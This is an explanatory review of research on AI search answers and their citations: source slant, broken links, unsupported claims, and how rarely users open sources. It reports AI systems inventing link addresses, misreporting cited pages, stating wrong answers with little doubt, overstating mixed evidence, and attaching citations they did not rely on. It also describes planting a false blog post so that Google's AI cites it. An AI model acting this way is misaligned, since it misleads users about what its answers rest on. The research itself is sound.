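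Few audits have measured the political leaning of cited sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic system wrote after searching the web. Of 153 references to news outlets with known audiences, 57% went to outlets whose audiences lean right. The sample is small, and an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to the slant of a particular article. Still, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, which is a serious gap in a public information service, whatever the reason.

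Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite less credible sites than ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that they do, but its ratings, which sort media outlets into broad classes, covered only about a fifth of the websites. Xu and colleagues found that cited sites were more credible, averaging 0.73 on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for first-page results. Their score covered more sites but left out many social media and company pages, and half of their searches were about sport. Neither result settles the matter for political questions, on which Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews had doubtful credibility ratings, against 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. They had ratings for only about half of the sources.

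The evidence is clearer on which kinds of site each system tends to cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that ChatGPT drew 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google's systems. In the study by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cited YouTube, which Google owns, most often, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more than ordinary results did, and government and academic health sites less. On questions about politicians, Gemini relied more than ordinary search did on Fandom, a collection of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia.

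Sometimes the text isn't balanced either. Grossman and colleagues found that a third of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no, for example on whether to restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Gemini did this in 5.6% of its answers. The study doesn't show whether those verdicts came from the retrieved pages or from the model.

### Pages written to be cited

A business called generative engine optimization (GEO) has grown up to help website owners get cited in chatbots' answers. Its best-known claim is that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces that figure to an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 five pages per question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to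 27.2%. Because the model was given the page, the experiment did not test whether a search would have found it. The researchers also did not strictly require the added statistics and references to be true.

Much of the trade's other advice does little. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage vanished when they compared pages on the same website, because popular sites use such blocks more often. A title or paragraph that closely matched the questions people ask did help. This rewards clear writing, but an advocacy group can just as easily publish a page called "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?"

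Some publishers spread falsehoods that chatbots then repeat. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in about a third of its tests, and that seven had linked to the network's articles. Writing later in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much smaller problem, with false claims in 5% of answers and links to pro-Kremlin disinformation sites in 8%. They thought chatbots mostly cited these sites when reliable ones had published little on the subject, which would make questions about such subjects the riskiest.

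Some of the pages that chatbots cite may also be written by AI. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which software that detects AI-written text flagged about 16% of the sources cited by four chatbots. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but a chatbot that cites one may be presenting another model's unsupported claim as outside evidence.

An answer can use a bad page as a source even if nobody intended to deceive. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza, based on a joke on Reddit, and to eat rocks, based on a satirical article. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, replied that few serious pages discuss eating rocks, and said the company had limited the use of satire and user-written content in answers that could mislead. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between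 Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua a few hours before it began. The AI Overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources, but the only one that reported his win was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

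## Whether the cited page supports the answer

A chatbot can find the right page and still misreport it. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The example comes from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, April 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

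### Citation recall and citation precision

Auditors use two standard measures of citation support. **Citation recall** is the share of statements needing support that get full support from their citations. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a chatbot explains how to register to vote in four statements with five links:

| Statement | Links | Links that support it | Full support? |
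|---|---|---|---|
| You can register online | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The deadline is October 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| You need a driver's licence or state ID number | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Students can use their college address | 1 | 0 | No |

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five links support their statement, so precision is 80%.

The two measures can differ widely. A chatbot that makes ten statements and attaches one good link to one of them has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. If it attaches five links to every statement, it may reach a high recall even though most of the links are useless. Neither precision nor recall measures whether a statement is true.

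Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge the answers of four early AI search engines. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their statement, ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines. Recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 58.7% for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Later audits followed this approach, though most use a language model as the judge.

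### Links that lead nowhere

The easiest failure to notice is a link that opens an error page, which is fairly rare in recent models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that 94% to 100% of the links from 11 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked.

A link can fail because someone removed the page or because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished the two by looking up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as stale. Otherwise they counted it as invented, which will sometimes be wrong because the archive doesn't save every page.

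Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% of all links were apparently invented. The worst results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, in which the system searches many times and writes a long report with citations. In OpenAI's deep research system, 10.1% of links failed, but about two thirds of those were to pages that had once existed. Failure rates also varied by subject. In a separate set of expert questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

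A reader who gets an error page can't tell whether the cited page has disappeared or never existed. A page that has disappeared may well have supported the claim, whereas an invented address is no evidence for it. Readers can search the archive themselves, though companies could save them the work. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links before finishing an answer, the rate of failed links fell below 1% for all three.

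Failure rates can be much higher when a task requires one particular page. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) tested eight chatbots on 200 excerpts from news articles, asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. The chatbots gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In 154 of its 200 answers, Grok 3 gave a link that led to an error page, and it often made up an address even after identifying the article correctly.

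OpenAI had called an earlier version of this exercise "an atypical test of our product", which is fair, since few people ask a chatbot to identify a quotation. The researchers also ran each query only once. The results therefore don't show how often links fail in ordinary answers. But in this test the chatbots seldom admitted that they couldn't find a page. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times, and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

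### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and had them search the web and write reports. For each claim, they checked whether the link worked, whether the cited page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. A language model made the last two judgements. The table shows six of the models, all of which now have successors.

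| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is close to citation precision. GPT-5.4's links always worked and usually led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations supported the facts. Someone who clicked a link and read only the headline would usually think the citation was sound.

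The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers treated it as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, although it may have belonged only to the last one. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. Neither choice explains why the models differed so much, since the same rules applied to all of them.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. A user would naturally expect more searching to make a report better founded.

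Earlier audits found the same problem. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) broke answers into single statements and compared each with the listed sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search engines and deep research systems. The deep research systems also often gave very one-sided answers to debate questions. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a medical audit called SourceCheckup found that answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved pages before answering.

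Most people encounter AI-written answers as short summaries in Google's search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of these summaries by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, at the request of the New York Times. Oumi searched Google for difficult factual questions with known answers, then checked whether 1,609 AI Overviews were correct and whether the cited text supported their claims. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The other 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited text didn't support.

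Support was also a poor guide to correctness. The cited pages supported about two thirds of the claims in correct overviews and still about half of those in incorrect ones. A reader who checked one claim in an incorrect overview and found it on the cited page could easily have trusted the rest.

Oumi compared overviews from late 2025 with those from early 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and found that the newer ones were more often correct but harder to check. On 158 questions used in both rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct but had an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The New York Times reported the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all answers. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

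Google objected that the questions didn't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi may also have marked some claims as unsupported when the support was further down the page. Links in AI Overviews often lead to a particular passage, and Oumi compared claims with those passages, not with whole pages. Oumi also used its own model to judge the claims, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

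For news, the largest test that used human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of four chatbots. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20%, and with context in 14%. The sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

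The journalists also counted answers that gave no source at all, so subtracting these percentages from 100 doesn't give citation precision. Gemini often gave no clickable citation in other tests that spring, which may explain part of its result. The prompts asked the chatbots to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. In one case, Gemini attributed a statement about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information.

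Unsupported claims aren't always inventions. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors inside three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, several AI agents pass notes to each other, with some agents searching, others summarising, and an "orchestrator" putting together the final report. The researchers tested each agent's sentences against the notes it had received. They sorted the errors into four types:

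- **Hallucination:** the notes don't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence matches the notes, but it depends on a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the notes had citations, but the agent left them out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

Agents that summarised a single page had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%, but in Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of sampled sentences were faulty when an agent summarised all the pages from a search together. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In many of the citation mistakes, the system had evidence for the claim but didn't give the reader a link to it.

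Readers can detect an unsupported claim by opening the cited page and looking for the claim, which is quick for a date on a short page and slow for one remark in an hour of video. The page may not give them the right answer, though. When Google's AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, it cited a Facebook page with photographs but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Anyone who opened all three would have had good reason to doubt the answer, but would have needed another source, such as the newspaper report from May 1986, to correct it.

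### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

A cited page may support only part of what an answer claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for when a model turns mixed or limited evidence into a more decisive conclusion. In one example, a report concluded that a certain type of image-recognition model needs far fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). The cited papers showed an advantage in particular comparisons, but also that such models often have as many parameters or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce.

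A simple test of whether a page supports a claim can miss overstatement, because some of the evidence does support the claim. The researchers therefore extracted each report's main conclusions and ran two searches through all the pages it cited, one for evidence supporting each conclusion and one for evidence limiting or contradicting it. They grouped the evidence by topic, and a language model then rated each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. They consider a conclusion rated 3 or higher materially misleading.

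The test, published in October 2026, covered seven systems. On 65 questions about research topics, the share of conclusions rated 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini's deep research system. These percentages depend a good deal on the judge. In a sample, a human rater agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more, although their ratings were almost always within a point of each other. The large differences between systems are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

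One cause is that the models often cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were extracts of typically 585 characters, or about a hundred words. A short extract may include a study's main finding but omit its limitations. When the researchers gave the models the full text of their cited pages and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Either change alone helped much less, so developers would need to supply the pages and also train or instruct the model to match its conclusions to them.

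The wording of a question can also encourage overstatement. Singha Roy and colleagues saw more of it when users asked which of two approaches was more promising, since the model tended to pick one and drop the qualifications. This is a serious fault for someone who wants an objective answer, because it hides the disagreement between the sources.

Careful readers can catch some overstatements. If the answer is that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but the cited study covers only restaurants in one state, the study's title may be enough to reveal the problem. But readers will miss a qualification that appears only in another cited page, or deep in a technical paper, unless they read nearly everything the answer cites, and then the chatbot has saved them very little work.

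### Pages that are wrong, and copies of other pages

If the cited page is wrong, checking the answer against it only confirms the error. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain showed this by publishing a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, in which he ranked himself first. A day later he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Google listed him first and mentioned his victory. The cited page fully supported the answer, so it would have passed an audit of citation recall and precision. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches, and false pages do have less influence on subjects that reliable sites cover well.

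A page can also be accurate but unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a source has to be adequate for what the user intends to do. To judge that, the user needs some knowledge of the subject or a second, independent source. A patient may find the answer's exact sentence about a drug on the cited page and not realise that the study behind it was ten years old and included nobody their age.

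Chatbots also cite copies of articles instead of the originals. In the test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT attributed a passage from a New York Times feature about an endangered whale to a website called DMS Retail, which had plagiarised the whole article. The newspaper had blocked OpenAI's software from reading its site. MIT Technology Review allowed access, but ChatGPT still cited a republished version of one of its articles. In the 2025 test, Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, despite its partnership with the publisher.

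Citing a faithful copy instead of the original doesn't affect recall or precision, because the copy supports the claim equally well. But it makes the source harder to judge, since the reader sees an unfamiliar website instead of a newspaper with a known record, and the copy may lack later corrections. Copies can also make one report look like two independent ones. Readers probably won't notice a copy unless it names its origin, but pasting a sentence from it into a search engine will often find the original.

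In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent Canadian news articles, using the companies' cheaper models with web search on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time, but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When a question named the outlet and asked for citations, the four models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. The models can evidently credit their sources, but often don't by default. The study tested attribution, so it doesn't show how many of the linked pages supported the answers.

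### Citations that played no part in the answer

A citation that supports a claim can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that the Marley museum opened in 1986. It writes that date, then finds a retrieved page that contains it and adds a link. The page supports the date, but the model would have given the same date without it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text. They designed an experiment to detect post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This is the highest rate they report, not an average for all chatbots, but it shows that checking only whether the cited page supports the answer can miss a common problem.

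Researchers who control a model's input can test whether a citation is faithful by altering the cited page. If they change 1986 to 1985, and the model still answers 1986 and cites the page, the model didn't get the date from that page. Users can't run this test, so they have no way to detect an unfaithful citation.

Citing a page the model didn't rely on may do little harm when the answer is a simple fact. A voter who finds the registration deadline on the county's current page has good evidence for it, however the model arrived at the date. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the sources it cites, matters more when the evidence is divided. A model might write from its training that minimum wages cause few job losses, then add links to studies that agree. Citation recall and precision could both be 100%. The reader would take the answer for a summary of what the search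 found, even though studies that disagreed would not have changed it.

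## How often people open the sources

Readers have to open a cited page to see whether it supports the answer and is up to date. Researchers can't easily observe whether people then check the answer against the page, but they can count referrals, which are visits to outside websites that start from a link in a chatbot or search engine. People also follow links to read more, buy something or use a tool, so the number of referrals is a rough upper limit on how often they check answers this way.

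### ChatGPT and Google on desktop computers

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, compared how often people went on to other websites from ChatGPT and from Google. They used records from October 2024 to July 2025 from Comscore, which logs the web requests of a panel of US households on desktop computers. During that time, OpenAI extended web search in ChatGPT from paying subscribers to everyone.

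The researchers counted sessions for ChatGPT and single queries for Google. A session is one conversation, and a new one starts if the user returns to it after more than an hour. They counted a visit to another website as a referral if the browser gave ChatGPT or Google as the page the user came from, and they left out sign-in pages and similar traffic.

About 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions included at least one referral, compared with 31.1% of about 62 million Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no referrals from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. ChatGPT's monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7%, but stayed well below Google's throughout.

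The gap was still 29 percentage points after Shi and colleagues adjusted for differences between households and between weeks, so it isn't due to ChatGPT attracting people who seldom click on anything. The comparison is between a whole ChatGPT conversation and a single Google query, which should, if anything, favour ChatGPT. The gap is larger when Google queries are also grouped into sessions, as the table shows. The table sorts sessions by the kind of site that made up at least half of the household's other browsing in the 30 minutes before and after.

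| Other browsing around the session | ChatGPT sessions with a referral | Google sessions with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 12.4% | 78.4% |
| Academic research | 11.6% | 63.0% |
| News | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| Online tools | 6.4% | 68.6% |
| Reference and knowledge | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| Social media | 4.9% | 66.3% |
| None that the researchers could classify | 3.9% | 55.3% |

Programmers and people doing research followed links most often, but they may not have been the most careful checkers. A programmer may open documentation because the work requires it. The rate was low for people browsing reference sites, a category that includes health information and US government pages, where a wrong answer could matter a good deal.

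Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search and may show no links, but Shi and colleagues couldn't exclude them from the 5.4% because they couldn't see the conversations. If only 17% of sessions had included a search, and every referral had come from one of those, the rate among them would have been about 31%, the same as for Google queries. The true share of sessions with a search is unknown. In the chats that ChatGPT users donated to Amani and colleagues, about 6% of exchanges involved a search, but a session can contain many exchanges. The Comscore data therefore show that ChatGPT seldom sends people to other websites, but not that people ignore the links they see.

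Comscore also missed some conversations. It recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to other sites, or about 41 for every 100 sessions, but only 5.4% of sessions had a referral. Either a few sessions produced many visits, or the researchers couldn't match many of the visits to a session. A separate check gives some reassurance that the referral rate was low. In July 2025, when Comscore recorded individual messages well, a referral followed 1.3% of them, whether or not the user had logged in.

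These records are now more than a year old. Shi and colleagues note that by November 2026 OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT's search volume was a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. More searches mean more answers with links, so the share of sessions with a referral may have risen even if people are no more inclined to click.

### Google pages with an AI Overview

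Missing links are not a problem in data on Google's AI Overviews, because Google gives sources with the summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had let the Pew Research Center record it in March 2025. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google search pages that month, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of their visits to pages with one, which is probably around 160 clicks in all.

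Search users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the result pages again in April, and Google may have changed some of the overviews by then. They counted a source as opened only if it was among the first three cited links and was the next page the person visited. On a phone, an overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have opened no cited source on 97 visits out of 100.

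These figures can't show that the overviews caused people to click less, because Google tends to add them to longer queries and to questions, and someone with a simple question may not need a website anyway. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query, but an experiment is better evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026) had participants install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary from the Indian School of Business, reports that the study had more than 1,000 participants and lasted two weeks. Where overviews appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by about 39.8%, and searches that ended without a visit to another site rose by about a third.

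The researchers write in ProMarket that they found no difference between participants who had seen overviews and those who had not in how long they stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left at once. Participants who had seen overviews also did not rate their searches as better. These results do not support Google's claim that the clicks that remain are of higher quality, and they give no sign that overviews lead people to check sources more carefully.

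Most Google searches now end without a visit to another site, with or without an overview. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that put the share at up to 68% of US searches in early 2026.

### A newspaper's own archive

People clicked cited sources far more often in an experiment at the Washington Post. In October and November 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers to one of two versions of its website's search page. One listed articles in the usual way, and the other put an AI answer above the same list, with links to up to five cited articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed what readers did immediately after each search.

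| Next action after a search | Ordinary results only | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article that an AI answer had cited | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Readers opened a cited article after 14.3% of searches, many times Pew's rate for AI Overviews. The other group's rate is zero because those readers saw no citations. Readers who had an AI answer opened an article of either kind after 46.4% of searches (the sum of the first two rows), compared with 52.9% for readers without one. But they searched more, so each opened about 5% more articles overall.

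Lee and colleagues counted an opened article as cited if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the same session, even if the reader found it in the list below the answer, so the 14.3% overstates how often readers clicked on citations. But some searches produced no real answer. The records contain 14,413 distinct answers for 24,683 searches, so the rate per answer may have been higher. Roughly a quarter of the readers who had AI answers opened a cited article at some point during the study.

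People have more reason to open sources when they search a newspaper's archive than when they use a general chatbot. Those who search the Post's website have usually come to read the Post, and often want a particular article, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT how long to boil an egg wants only the number. The Post's links also led to pages on the same familiar site, so readers didn't have to decide whether to trust an unknown publisher. And the answers drew on news stories, which contain much more than a summary can.

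Clicks are weak evidence of whether readers checked the answers. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for detail, to verify something or to fill a gap in the answer, and that a reader who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. A reader who did check would have compared the Post's summary with the Post's own reporting, which can reveal the AI's mistakes but not the newspaper's.

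The experiment shows that many people open a source when they want what it contains and the link is easy to follow, so low click rates aren't inevitable.

### What people say they do

Surveys produce much higher figures. In the 2026 survey on news habits by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which covered 27 countries and territories, 4% of people said they always or often click through to the original news source from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

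These are percentages of everyone in the survey, including people who never use a chatbot for news. PPC Land, a marketing news site, presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users. The Decoder described it correctly, but under a heading that said almost nobody clicks through. Only 9% of respondents in those countries used chatbots for news. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 42% of those users said they always or often click through, which is 3.8% of all respondents and consistent with the 4%. The same calculation works for South Korea, where 14% use chatbots for news and 56% of those say they often click, or 8% of all respondents.

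Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the survey report, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that the 4% figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news. The figure therefore can't show that chatbot users click less than search engine users.

However, the 42% covers only people who use chatbots for news, and they tend to follow the news closely. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. They may well open more sources than someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals.

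The Reuters Institute also asked people why they click, and they could give several reasons. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to check something. The Decoder reports that 44% wanted to verify the news and 43% wanted to find out about the source.

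This is the best evidence that some people use displayed sources as the companies intend. It also suggests how much the click rates overstate checking. If the 44% applied equally to people who click often, about 18% of those who use chatbots for news would click often and sometimes do so to verify an answer, though they may not verify most answers.

The polling company Ipsos asked people in a British survey what they would do, not what they had done. The survey was for the Association of Online Publishers, which represents news and magazine publishers, and *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports the results from the publishers' side. Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. The article's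 subheading misreports the ChatGPT result as one in four users who "say they click".

People's stated intentions are a poor guide to how often they open sources. About a third of the British respondents said they would click a link in a search with an AI Overview, while Pew's American panel clicked a cited source on about one visit in 100. The two groups live in different countries and had different questions in mind, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

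The survey is more useful on why people don't click. According to Reeves, around a third of users feel no need to click if they completely distrust the source, and the same proportion feel no need if they completely trust it. Users who trust the source see a respected name and take the answer as good enough, but they have read only the chatbot's version of the publisher's article, which may not match the original.

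### Why the figures differ so much

Published rates range from 1% to 42%, and most of them can be correct at once because they measure different things. In the Comscore data, a referral from ChatGPT followed 1.3% of messages, occurred in 5.4% of sessions, and occurred at least once in 25.6% of households. A person who sends 80 messages in 20 sessions and opens one link would have a rate of 1.25%, 5% or 100%, depending on whether the researcher divides by messages, sessions or people.

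Click rates can differ because studies count clicks differently. Shi and colleagues found a click to another site after 31.1% of Google queries, counting any visit before the next search. Chapekis and colleagues found a click on a result after only 15% of visits to results pages without an overview, but they counted only the next page visited, and only if it matched a link they found when they collected the results again. Differences of a few percentage points between studies therefore mean very little.

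Desktop panels miss what people do on phones. They also miss visits that carry no record of where the user came from. If someone reads an answer on a phone and then types the address of a newspaper it cites into a laptop, the visit isn't recorded as a referral.

The Reuters Institute warns that people answering surveys may misremember what they did or give answers that make them look good. Most people know they are supposed to check their sources, so they may overstate how often they do. "Often" has no fixed meaning either, so someone who opens one link for every five answers might honestly choose it.

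Some people check an answer by searching for the claim themselves instead of opening its links. Households visited Google, Bing or Yahoo within 30 minutes of 79% of their ChatGPT sessions. Some of those visits were surely to check an answer, but people use search engines so much that many would have happened anyway.

Shi and colleagues also followed 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly. In the first four weeks, these households made about nine more conventional searches a week than comparable households that hadn't yet started. By weeks 20 to 30, they were making about 14 fewer, a drop of 39% from their earlier average. New users may test the chatbot against a search engine at first and later stop. Or people may start using ChatGPT when a new project gives them more to look up, and later move ordinary questions to it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

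Recorded clicks are better evidence than surveys of how often people open sources, though surveys are more useful for understanding why. Nobody has yet measured how often someone who sees a linked claim opens the page and compares the two, which is what matters most for the companies' promise. The recorded click rates suggest that this happens for a small percentage of answers. In Ouyang and Narechania's small study, students asked to judge whether answers were accurate also seldom clicked the references.

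### Wikipedia's references

Readers rarely opened references even before chatbots. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over a month. Readers clicked through to a cited source on 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on phones. If chatbot users also open sources less often on phones, the desktop figures from Comscore overstate how often people open sources in general.

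Readers clicked on references more often in short articles and in articles of lower quality. The researchers took this to mean that people turn to references mostly when the article doesn't contain what they want. That fits with the reasons people gave the Reuters Institute, where wanting more detail ranked above wanting to verify.

Compared with Wikipedia, the 1% figure for AI Overviews doesn't suggest that people have become unusually careless. The comparison is loose, since a page view isn't the same as a search, and many visits to Wikipedia are for a quick fact in a long article with hundreds of references. Still, by 2020 there was good reason to doubt that readers would verify AI answers through links.

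### When it is reasonable not to check

People who don't open sources aren't necessarily making a mistake. Checking takes time, and most answers don't matter enough to repay it. Someone who wants only to avoid losses should check when

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking.

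Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. A person wants to know which year a film came out. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they would spend five minutes to avoid the embarrassment of a mistake. Checking would save them the equivalent of 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 minutes on average but take two minutes, so it isn't worth doing.

In the October test by Innovating for the Public Good, 5.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting could have led to a serious mistake, such as a missed deadline. If checking still takes two minutes and has the same chance of finding the error, it is worthwhile for a voter who would give up more than about 42 minutes to avoid the mistake. Most people who care enough to ask would probably give up more than that to avoid losing their vote.

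The voter doesn't have to open every link. It is enough to check the claim on which the decision depends, such as the deadline.

This reasoning depends on *d*, which may be low for cited pages. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the cited text often supported claims in incorrect answers too. By Oumi's figures, an overview has a 9% chance of being wrong. If a reader picks one claim at random and finds that the source supports it, that chance falls only to about 7%. If the source doesn't support it, the chance rises to about 13%. Checking the claim the answer depends on would tell the reader more, but a cited page can also be wrong or out of date. A voter looking up a deadline is often better off ignoring the links and going straight to the election office's website, but a researcher counting referrals would record that voter as someone who didn't click.

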